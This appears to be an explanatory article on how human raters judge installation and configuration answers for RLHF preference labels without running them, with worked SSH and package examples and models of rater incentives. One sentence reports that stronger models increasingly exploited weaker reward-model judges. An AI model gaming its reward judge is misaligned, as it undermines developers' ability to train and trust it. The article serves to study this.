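# Judging Setup and Configuration Instructions Without Running Them: Verification Costs in Human Preference Labels

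## Preference labels and answers that must be run to be judged

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In later stages, together called post-training, developers shape how the model answers requests, partly using human judgement. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such labels to change the model's behaviour.

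Some answers are hard to judge just by reading them. If a user asks how to install a program, open a port in a firewall or change a system setting, the answer is a set of steps, and a fluent, well-organised answer may fail at its second command. A rater finds this out by running the commands, which takes far more effort than reading them. Few researchers have directly studied how raters judge such answers, so some of the evidence has to come from studies of code in general.

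### How raters produce labels

To produce a preference label, a rater reads one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, bluer wavelengths more. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". Anyone who reads both can label the pair in seconds.

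Some rating interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no tie option. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that even the eight-point ratings were reduced to a choice of one answer over the other before a reward model learned from them. If two raters prefer the same answer, their labels are therefore identical, even if one had only a faint leaning and the other spent an hour testing both answers.

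Preference labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Coding raters are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead.

A label also records only which of two answers the rater preferred, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. When two installation guides both fail, the rater still picks one, and the label doesn't show that both failed. Researchers have found that raters can give too much weight to an answer's opening words and are also swayed by its length and formatting, all of which they can see without running anything.

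### From choices to scores

Raters cannot score every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

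Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a chance of about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. The older form of the model gives each item a positive strength p and sets A's chance at p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r gives the formula above and lets a neural network output any real number as the score r.

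To fit the scores, the developer gives the reward model a prompt with the chosen and rejected answers and adjusts the model to make the rater's choice more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. It is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Over many pairs, the scores settle where they best predict raters' choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a second penalty that keeps the main model close to where it started.

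The formula assumes that a rater perceives one quality in each answer, compares the two amounts, and errs by chance, more often when the amounts are close. It also puts all raters on the same scale. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and, in *Lecture 8*, lists the ways in which real people depart from it: their preferences drift, change with the framing of the question, can be circular, and have several dimensions that a single number cannot capture.

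Answers that must be run to be judged pose a further problem because the formula has no term for what the rater knew. If raters pick a polished but broken answer over a working one 60% of the time, the fitted scores will put the broken answer about 0.4 ahead, the same lead a working answer would get for winning 60% of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

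### Poems, sums and procedural answers

How well a rater can judge an answer by reading it depends on the kind of answer. In a lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. There is no correct poem, and a rater who has read both has all the evidence there is.

An arithmetic result has a correct value, but a rater can check it with little more than reading. A rater who doubts that 17 × 24 is 408 can redo the multiplication on paper. A longer calculation takes more patience but still needs nothing from outside the text.

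A procedural answer tells the user what to run, install or set, and it is correct only if following it produces the requested result. For example, a user might want the Python library requests on a server running Debian, a version of Linux. One answer gives the command `sudo pip install requests`, and the other gives `sudo apt install python3-requests`. Both look plausible, and both work on Debian 11. On Debian 12 the first one stops with an error, because that release blocks pip, Python's own installer, from changing the system's copy of Python. Whether an answer is correct therefore depends on the environment in which someone carries it out, meaning the machine, software versions, files, accounts and permissions. The user may not have mentioned the Debian version.

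An experienced administrator may spot this trap by reading, but nobody knows every such trap, and a rater who misses one gets no sign that anything is wrong. Judging by reading means labelling a comparison from the text of the answers alone, and judging by running means labelling it after following the answers and observing the results. There is nothing to run for the goldfish poems, but the two methods can produce opposite labels for the two Debian commands.

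### Two different gaps

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) describes a similar but distinct idea, well known in AI research, that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but moments to confirm. Other tasks lack this property. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. A version of this idea underlies preference labels. According to Lambert, a core reason for collecting them is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

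Wei compares the work of producing a solution with the work of checking it. For procedural answers, the gap that causes trouble is between two ways of checking, reading and testing. Verification cost is the time, money, equipment and access needed to find out whether an answer works. Verification cost asymmetry is how much more it takes to test a procedural answer than to read it. The asymmetry is small for a command that lists the files in a folder and very large for a change to a company's mail server.

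Wei notes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly check whether the site works. This quick check requires a site that is already running. If the layperson has only the source code, somebody must first supply servers, databases and accounts. Wei also counts following another person's data-processing code among the tasks that take as long to verify as to write.

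Raters often can't test a configuration answer, even when the person who needs it could do so easily. An administrator might spend an afternoon working out how to make a web server deliver a site over an encrypted connection, then check the result in a few seconds by opening the page. The task is therefore easy to verify in Wei's sense. But a rater comparing two proposed answers may have only a browser tab and five minutes, with no server, domain name or certificate. A fair test would also need two fresh machines, because the first answer alters whatever machine it runs on. The rater therefore labels the answers after reading them, without running either one.

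Wei describes narrowing such gaps by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare the marker from reading the code. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", a rule of thumb that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it. A task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A developer with prepared machines and tests can meet most of these conditions for many configuration tasks. For the same tasks, the rater with the browser tab meets the first condition and perhaps no other. How hard an answer is to verify therefore depends on who is checking and what tools they have, as well as on the answer itself.

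### Human labels and checked rewards in 2025 and 2026

Developers have built much of their recent training around that advance work. An automatic checker is a program that runs or analyses an answer and reports whether it meets a stated condition. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these reports in place of a reward model's scores. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to the scale, variety and verifiability of its synthetic tasks and environments, and says it used no new training algorithm.

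Preference judgements remain in use alongside the checkers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a broad RLVR stage that includes command-line work, software engineering and mathematics. For conversation, NVIDIA trains a separate chat model through several rounds of RLHF and transfers its skills to the final model. The judge in those rounds is a generative reward model, a language model that compares two answers and outputs scores and a ranking. NVIDIA adopted a larger judge because stronger models increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller judges.

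That kind of judge is trained on human labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one on two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and a subset of votes from the public comparison site Arena, together with synthetic safety data. The judge was rewarded for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data mixture and has the judge compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. If the original raters judged installation advice by reading it rather than running it, a judge that matches them perfectly has learned to do the same, and it repeats that judgement far more often than any rater could.

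Some developers now need few or no new labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaces the conventional reward model with the model itself, which judges answers against written rubrics, with a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new annotations, so it inherits any flaws in the judgements behind that reward model.

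Other developers still collect preferences from people. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

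A controlled experiment helps to explain why developers keep both kinds of reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on 5,000 prompts per run, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The model trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 61.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of open-ended conversation. No run that used only a checker scored above 35.1%. On mathematics, the choice of reward mattered little. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, runs trained on mathematics or general-knowledge prompts scored 61 to 62% with a checker and 56 to 58% with the reward model. Those exercises need only a Python interpreter, so the small difference is weak evidence about installation or system settings, where much more can vary between machines.

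Procedural answers fall on both sides of this division. When a model works in a terminal that the developer has prepared, a checker can inspect the machine's final state. When a user types the same request into a chat window, there is usually no machine or test, and the answer is more likely to be scored by a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model asked to rate or compare answers) whose standards derive from human preference labels. Human labels matter most for these chat requests, where raters are also least able to run the answers they judge.

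The next sections cover how much time and effort a check takes, when raters will make one, what studies of raters have found, and what models learn from unchecked labels. Later sections cover the remedies: giving raters a place to run answers, checking answers automatically and training on the results, and deciding who or what should judge each comparison.

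## What it takes to check a command, an installation or a setting

To test a procedural answer, a rater has to prepare a machine, follow the steps, look for the requested effect, sometimes wait for it, and repair whatever the test broke. Some answers also need permissions or equipment that the rater doesn't have. A small, well-chosen test can often avoid most of these requirements.

### Where the time and money go

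Preparing the environment often takes the most work. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers can't run every program they want to compare. A program may need a graphics card or exact software versions, these requirements may not be clear from its code, and even known requirements can be too cumbersome to set up. The same work limits the size of test collections. NL2Bash, a collection of English requests paired with shell commands, has 9,305 pairs, while InterCode, a subset that people can run, has 224. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the need to configure an environment for each command.

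Liu and colleagues timed developers as they compared pairs of code answers. Each comparison took 7.8 minutes on average, and about one in a hundred took 26 minutes or more. Three developers judged each pair, so each label took 23.4 minutes of work. Most of the pairs were short Python programs with no server to install, so comparing two server set-ups would probably take longer.

A rater can follow every step and still miss a failure. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, asked 16 people to complete PowerPoint and Excel tasks with help from assistants that used GPT-4. The participants had the software in front of them, yet they often followed wrong instructions word for word without noticing the errors. They were ordinary users rather than paid raters, and the models are now old. Still, a rater needs to know what result to look for. For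 example, a message confirming a new firewall rule doesn't show that outside traffic can get through.

Some results take time to appear. A rater can't check a nightly backup until it runs, and another program may later reverse a change that worked at first. Red Hat's *50-cloud-init.conf keeps getting recreated and disable SSH password authentication* describes a settings file on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.2 that kept reappearing and turning off password login over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine. A rater who deleted the file and tested at once could have recorded a success before it came back.

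Tests can also do damage. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, warned that a new settings file overrode the password setting on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so users could not log in to their own machines. A rater who breaks a machine in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, can discard it, but repairing a real server may take longer than the test.

Even with extra time, a rater may not have the access needed to check a setting. Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules for who may sign in to a company's services, requires at least a P1 licence, which costs $6 a month according to the technology site Petri. The rater also needs an administrator's role in some organisation. A trial organisation would provide that role, but it would lack the users, devices and existing rules of the company in the question.

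### One-line shell commands

One-line commands usually take the least effort to test, but a test can still miss a failure. Westenfelder and colleagues give `find /workspace -type f -amin +60` as the answer to a request for files accessed over an hour ago. The command matches the request, and its syntax is correct. But most Linux systems reduce disk writes by recording a new access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded access, or if that record is more than a day old. A file opened at 9:00 and again at 11:55 can therefore appear in the list at noon.

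The easiest test is to open a file twice, a minute apart, and print its recorded access time after each opening. If the time doesn't change, the command can't reliably find what the user wants. A more obvious test would pass despite this problem, because `find` would list a file that the rater created and gave an access time two hours in the past.

More careful reading can't settle every case. Bash, the usual Linux command language, is a full programming language, and Westenfelder and colleagues point out that no method can always decide before execution whether two commands are equivalent. Running a command can also mislead, because a valid command fails when a file, variable or utility it needs is missing.

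### Installation scripts and invented packages

Python and JavaScript programmers download packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from the public registries PyPI and npm. A model can write an installation script with a plausible package name that neither registry holds, an error that researchers call package hallucination.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They collected the names in each answer's installation commands, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages would help with the original question. They compared all the names with the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474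 different names.

Models often repeat these invented names. When the researchers ran the same prompt repeatedly, about 45% of the invented names came back every time, according to their later summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025). Two answers from the same model may therefore include the same invented package, so a rater can't take their agreement as confirmation that it exists.

Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented, close to the average for commercial models in the earlier study, and 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented package. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov did not test models that could search for packages before answering, which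 might do much better.

The easiest test is to look up the package name in the registry, which takes seconds and needs no prepared machine, but the rater must look up the right name. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of shared invented names because the code correctly loaded real packages whose names inside Python differ from their names in the registry.

If a package name is missing from the registry, the installation command will fail, but finding the name there doesn't show that it belongs to the right package. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the names they flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. The real image library is called Pillow, but programs load it as `PIL`, so an instruction to install `pil` looks right, and a search for the name finds a package.

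Some lookalikes are dangerous because anyone can register a package name that a model invented and wait for users to install it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. A stronger test is to install the package in a sandbox, load it and call the function that the answer uses. The sandbox matters because installing a package can run its author's code.

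Installation scripts also download files. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes models that name outside components their owners have removed or abandoned. A labeler can find the removed ones by requesting each address without running the script.

### Configuration files

A correct line in a configuration file can have no effect. Suppose a user wants SSH to listen on port 2222 instead of port 22. An answer might be to change the `Port` line in the SSH server's main configuration file and restart the SSH service. On recent Ubuntu releases this isn't enough, because systemd, the program that starts services, opens the port for the SSH server and keeps using the old number. A comment in Ubuntu's default file, quoted in Dzurick's *Add comments to default config to explain Ubuntu deltas*, gives the two missing commands,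 `systemctl daemon-reload` and `systemctl restart ssh.socket`.

The easiest test is to try connecting to port 2222. A rater who is already logged in to the server can run `ss -tln`, which lists the open ports in about a second. Neither test requires the rater to understand why the change failed.

### Menu paths in administration consoles

Menu paths go out of date when a company rearranges its console. Three sets of instructions for reaching Conditional Access illustrate this:

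- *Demo*, an older course exercise, starts in the Azure portal and goes through Azure Active Directory and then Security.
- Microsoft's *Lab* starts in the newer Entra admin center and goes through Protection.
- *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's documentation, has the administrator open Entra ID and then Conditional Access.

All three look equally plausible, and a model may have learned any of them from pages that are still online. No study in this literature measures how often models give outdated menu paths, but measurements on code suggest that outdated knowledge is common. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites one study in which 25 to 38% of models' calls to eight Python libraries used functions the developers had marked for retirement. It also cites a benchmark on which leading models succeeded at only 48 to 51% of tasks tied to a particular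 software version. Both results predate the newest models.

The easiest way to check a menu path is to compare it with the vendor's current documentation, which doesn't require an account. This will reveal a moved menu, but the documentation may lag behind the console. Finding the menu also doesn't show that the setting works as intended, which the rater can check only by signing in with a suitable role.

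Sometimes a button is replaced by a similar one that does something else. According to Dirteam's *What's New in Entra ID for October 2025* (2025), Microsoft planned to replace a button labelled "Revoke multifactor authentication sessions" with one labelled "Revoke sessions" from February 2026. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity. The old button affected only one way of enforcing that requirement, while the new one ends all of a user's sessions. An administrator following old advice may assume that only the label has changed and sign a colleague out of every session. A rater could discover the difference by signing in as a test user on a second device and pressing the button.

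### Two answers about SSH passwords

A user asks how to disable password login over SSH on an Ubuntu server, so that people can log in only with cryptographic keys.

The first answer tells the user to open `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, set `PasswordAuthentication no`, run `sudo sshd -t` to check for mistakes, and restart the service. The second answer gives the same steps, but before the check it also has the user replace the contents of `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/50-cloud-init.conf` with `PasswordAuthentication no`.

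Both answers read well. The first is shorter and follows a procedure that most server administrators know. A rater could easily mistake the second file for clutter.

Whether the second file matters depends on the order in which the SSH server reads its settings. For most settings, the server uses the first value it finds, according to OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the manual from the project that develops OpenSSH. An `Include` line pulls in other files, in alphabetical order if there are several. Ubuntu's *sshd_config* shows that the packaged main file includes every `.conf` file in `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/`. In Launchpad's *sshd overrides … apply in reverse lexographic order*, the package's maintainer explains that this line is at the start of the main file because the first value takes precedence. A value in one of these drop-in files therefore overrides a later value in the main file.

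This surprises even people who work on Ubuntu. The person who opened that report had expected later files to override earlier ones. Launchpad's *cloud-init cloud-config for ssh broken in jammy* records that developers mistakenly numbered a drop-in file 10 instead of 60, so it came before the file numbered 50 and blocked users' requests to enable password login.

The extra file in the second answer belongs to cloud-init, a program that applies initial settings to a new machine. Launchpad's *cloud-init enables ssh password auth in an unexpected config file* reports that when someone installs Ubuntu Server 24.04 from the standard installation image, the installer enables password login by default and cloud-init writes `PasswordAuthentication yes` to the drop-in file. On such a server, changing only the main file doesn't turn off password login, though the user may believe it does.

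The check in both answers won't reveal this. According to OpenBSD's *sshd* manual page, the `-t` option checks only that the configuration is valid and the server's keys are sound. A `yes` in one file and a `no` in another are both valid, so the check passes for both answers.

`sudo sshd -T`, with a capital T, is a much better test because it prints the settings that result from combining all the files. The output includes `passwordauthentication yes` after applying the first answer and `passwordauthentication no` after applying the second. The command takes seconds but normally needs administrator rights, because ordinary users can't read the server's private keys.

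The rater can also try to log in from another machine with `ssh -o PubkeyAuthentication=no user@server`, which stops the client from using a key. The server prompts for a password if the first answer has been applied and refuses the connection if the second has. On Launchpad, a developer used both `sshd -T` and this kind of login to check a fix to Ubuntu's cloud images.

The login attempt more directly tests what the user wants. `sshd -T` reads the files on disk, but a running server keeps its old settings until it reloads them, so a user who forgets to restart the service can see `no` while the server still accepts passwords. A second setting, `KbdInteractiveAuthentication`, can also produce a password prompt. It is on by default in OpenSSH, although Debian's *sshd_config* shows that the Debian package turns it off. A rater who looks only at the `passwordauthentication` line would overlook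 this setting. One login attempt may not reveal every case either, because a `Match` block in the configuration can set different rules for particular users or addresses.

On a server with no drop-in file, both answers work. Ubuntu's ready-made cloud images have a drop-in file that turns password login off, according to a copy of their build script kept by Lubuntu. The table shows whether the server accepts passwords before and after the user follows each answer, assuming they restart the service and have changed nothing else.

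| Server | Before | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in file contains `PasswordAuthentication yes` | Yes | Yes | No |
| No drop-in file | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud image whose drop-in file contains `PasswordAuthentication no` | No | No | No |

As with the two Debian commands, the correct preference label depends on the machine. If the drop-in file enables passwords, the rater should prefer the second answer, because the first one fails. If there is no such file, both succeed, and a rater may reasonably prefer the shorter one. The user asked for help with "an Ubuntu server," which could be either case. On the cloud image, an answer that changed nothing would also pass the login test, so before following either answer, the rater needs to check that password login works.

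### What one run can prove

One failed run in the right environment refutes an answer. If the user's server has the overriding drop-in file, and a rater who follows the first answer correctly on a matching machine still gets a password prompt, the answer is wrong. But a Debian command that fails on a Mac may still work on Debian.

One successful run shows only that the answer works in that environment. Suppose an answer fails on a share q of the machines users might have, and a rater tests it on n of those machines, chosen at random. The chance that every test succeeds is (1 − q)^n. If the answer fails on 10% of machines, five tests will all succeed about 59% of the time, and the rater needs 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

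Raters can do better by testing an answer on machines where it is likely to fail. One test on a server installed from the Ubuntu 24.04 image reveals the flaw in the first SSH answer, but tests on the cloud image would not reveal it, however many succeeded. To choose that server, however, the rater has to suspect that another file might override the main configuration file.

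## When a rater will check, and what happens to the label otherwise

A rater who could test two answers still has to decide whether testing is worth the effort. The simple model below uses invented figures to illustrate how pay and the effort testing takes can lead even a conscientious rater to judge by reading, and how that affects the labels.

### The rater's decision

Let q be the probability that a rater labels a comparison correctly after running both answers, and r the probability after only reading them. Let c be the extra cost of running the answers, and V what a correct label is worth to the rater, whether in pay, future work or pride in the job. The rater runs the answers when

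V(q - r) > c

The left side is the expected gain from checking. It is zero for the goldfish poems, where the rater would learn nothing from running that reading doesn't show, and large when reading is unreliable and the rater has a strong reason to judge correctly.

Suppose a buyer pays $2 per comparison, and a rater needs 3 minutes to read a pair of answers or 25 minutes to read and run them. The rater earns $40 an hour by only reading and $4.80 an hour by also running the answers. The cost of checking, c, is about $14.67, which the rater could earn by reading other pairs for the extra 22 minutes. If q is 0.95 and r is 0.55, running the answers raises the chance of a correct label by 0.40, so checking is worthwhile for the rater only if V exceeds $36.67. Even if the buyer caught every wrong label and refused to pay for it, a correct label would be worth only $2 to the rater, and the expected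 gain from checking would be 80 cents.

To earn $40 an hour at 80 cents per comparison, a rater can spend only 72 seconds on each one. This rater might look up a package name or run one command on a machine that is already open, but won't set up a fresh server. The buyer would have to pay about $16.67 for each comparison the rater runs to make running the instructions as profitable as reading them. Hourly pay removes much of the pressure to hurry, although a quota of comparisons per hour brings it back.

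The rater also has to guess r. A rater who expects to be right 90% of the time by reading will expect to gain only 0.05 from running the instructions, even if r is actually 0.40. Raters can easily make this mistake with unfamiliar software, because they never find out that an answer they didn't run would have failed.

### Evidence that people weigh the effort

In psychology, satisficing means settling for a good enough choice instead of searching for the best one. It helps explain overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice that depends on costs and benefits, so it is not inevitable. In five studies with 731 participants, they asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and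 was right 80% of the time.

People checked less often when checking took more effort. Participants who saw only the AI's suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was highlighted, since they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and helped no more than showing the exit alone. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

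In another study, 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. These results support the direction of both effects in the model, but they don't show how often a paid rater would run a configuration answer, because checking a server setting requires a server, while everything needed to check a maze is on the screen.

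*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies survey research on how people answer when they have no opinion to preference labels. It cites Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related, and later evidence that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". A rater who has run neither of two installation guides may have no idea which one works, but is still asked which is better. Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with value judgements, and they accept that labels are probably sound when one answer is clearly better. But a clear difference between two procedural answers may appear only when someone runs them.

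### How accurate the labels are

If raters run a share e of the comparisons and read the rest, the accuracy of their labels is

a = e × q + (1 - e) × r

Suppose raters run one comparison in ten, so e is 0.1, and q is 0.95. If reading is right 55% of the time, then a = 0.095 + 0.495 = 0.59. If reading is right only 40% of the time, then a = 0.095 + 0.36 = 0.455, which is worse than coin flips, and the buyer would do better to reverse all the labels. In that case, raters would have to run about 18% of the comparisons to match coin flips and about 73% to reach an accuracy of 0.80.

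The formula treats all comparisons alike, but raters will tend to run the ones that are easy to test. If they check a tenth of the comparisons, that tenth could include most of the one-line commands and hardly any of the server set-ups. Accuracy on the server set-ups would then be much lower than the average.

Accuracy can fall below one half because a rater who reads isn't guessing at random. The rater looks for signs of quality, such as completeness, confidence and tidy formatting, and the broken answer can show more of them. If a rater always picks the answer that looks more complete, and the broken answer looks more complete in 60% of pairs, then r is 0.40. An invented package can produce this effect by reducing a six-step installation to one neat line. The two SSH answers can also produce it on a server where the shorter one fails.

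Researchers have described the same tendency in other tasks. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note that someone who judges code without understanding its syntax may fall back on style. They also cite evidence that an assertive tone can distort people's judgements of whether an answer is true. Only measurements of raters could show how often r falls below one half for configuration answers.

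Some models of raters rule this case out. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a rater judges some comparisons carefully and labels the others at random, which amounts to fixing r at one half. Careless labels then dilute the careful ones but never push the result towards the wrong answer. This may describe a tired rater comparing poems, but it leaves out the rater who reads closely and is misled.

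### Noise, bias and majority votes

Buyers often collect several labels for the same comparison and keep the majority choice. If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 - a)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The table shows the same calculation for the two cases above and for a panel of 101 raters.

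| Accuracy when reading | One label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the raters' errors behave like random noise, so extra labels average them out. In the second row, the errors are biased towards the wrong answer, so extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Real collections mix both kinds of comparison, so an average above one half doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Suppose raters who only read are right 90% of the time on half the comparisons and 20% of the time on the other, misleading half. Their average is still 0.55, and running one comparison in ten still raises it to 0.59. But a majority of three such raters is right about 97% of the time on the easy half and 19% on the misleading half, which averages 0.58, slightly worse than one rater alone. As more raters are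 added, accuracy would approach 0.50, because the majority would be almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the misleading half.

The buyer can't detect this by measuring how often raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is independently right with probability a, this happens with probability a² + (1 - a)², which is 0.82 whether a is 0.9 or 0.1. High agreement shows that the raters are responding to the same thing, which could be whether the answer works or how polished it looks.

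Asking the same rater twice doesn't solve the problem either. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose repeating some comparisons and checking whether the two labels match, which catches people who choose at random. But a rater who always prefers the more complete-looking answer will also give matching labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of consistency checks, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently judge the wrong quality.

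Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent ratings in two collections of human feedback were skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed, for 18.6% of prompts, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings concerned values and harm, so the figures don't carry over to shell commands, but they do show that a buyer can't assume unreliable raters cancel one another out.

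### Test questions with known answers

Buyers can raise V by mixing in test questions whose answers they already know and tying pay to the results. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract that adds a bonus to base pay for raters who do well enough on such questions. They conclude that a good test question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work.

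Researchers tried two kinds of test question with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. One kind looked like an ordinary comparison, while the other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared people who passed every test question with people who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining comparisons was larger for the ordinary-looking questions, so those questions were better for identifying careful raters.

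Their method of choosing test questions would work less well for procedural answers. It selects the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. If the human labels came from reading the answers, the method will favour installation questions that look obvious on the page, and a rater can pass those without running anything. Some of the answers in the key may also be wrong. A buyer who wants raters to run answers needs an answer key made by running the instructions, and should include pairs in which the broken answer looks better.

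Other common checks on raters can also miss labels that favour broken instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference collection that used attention tests and asked for written reasons for 28% of labels. The organisers removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed checks. Such checks can expose people who click at random or paste in a chatbot's reasons, but a rater can still write a thoughtful explanation for preferring commands that don't work.

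Even good test questions may not give raters enough incentive to run the instructions when running them is expensive. In the invented example, V had to exceed $36.67. If one comparison in twenty is a hidden test, a wrong answer to it would have to cost the rater about $733. For a check that takes one extra minute, the figure is about $33. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that harsh penalties would allow a buyer to check only a small fraction of the work, but that most real schemes can't pay people less than nothing. A $733 penalty isn't feasible for $2 comparisons, so making the check cheaper is the more practical way to get raters to do it.

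If a bonus depends on reaching a threshold, raters can also save effort by aiming just above it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a buyer's result with the ideal in which the buyer can see each rater's effort directly. Under their assumptions, the buyer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus, and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality, where n is the number of monitored labels. Four times as many monitored labels therefore cut the shortfall to a little under half with a single bonus, and to a quarter with steadily rising pay.

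The buyer also has to maintain the answer key. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred test questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set. A key for procedural answers can also go out of date. If it marks `sudo pip install requests` as correct on Debian 11, that question would need a new answer for Debian 12.

An expert could instead review a sample of ordinary labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three preference datasets, an expert would need to inspect at least 100 to 500 labels to judge one rater's care reliably, mainly because many comparisons were close calls. Running the answers often makes the better one clearer, so fewer labels might be enough for procedural answers. But at 25 minutes each, 100 labels would take about 42 hours.

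### Paying raters to agree

A buyer without an answer key can pay raters for agreeing with one another. In the simplest scheme, output agreement, a rater earns money when their label matches another rater's label for the same comparison. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) traces the idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. This works well for a picture of a dog because the true description is also the one the other player is likely to give.

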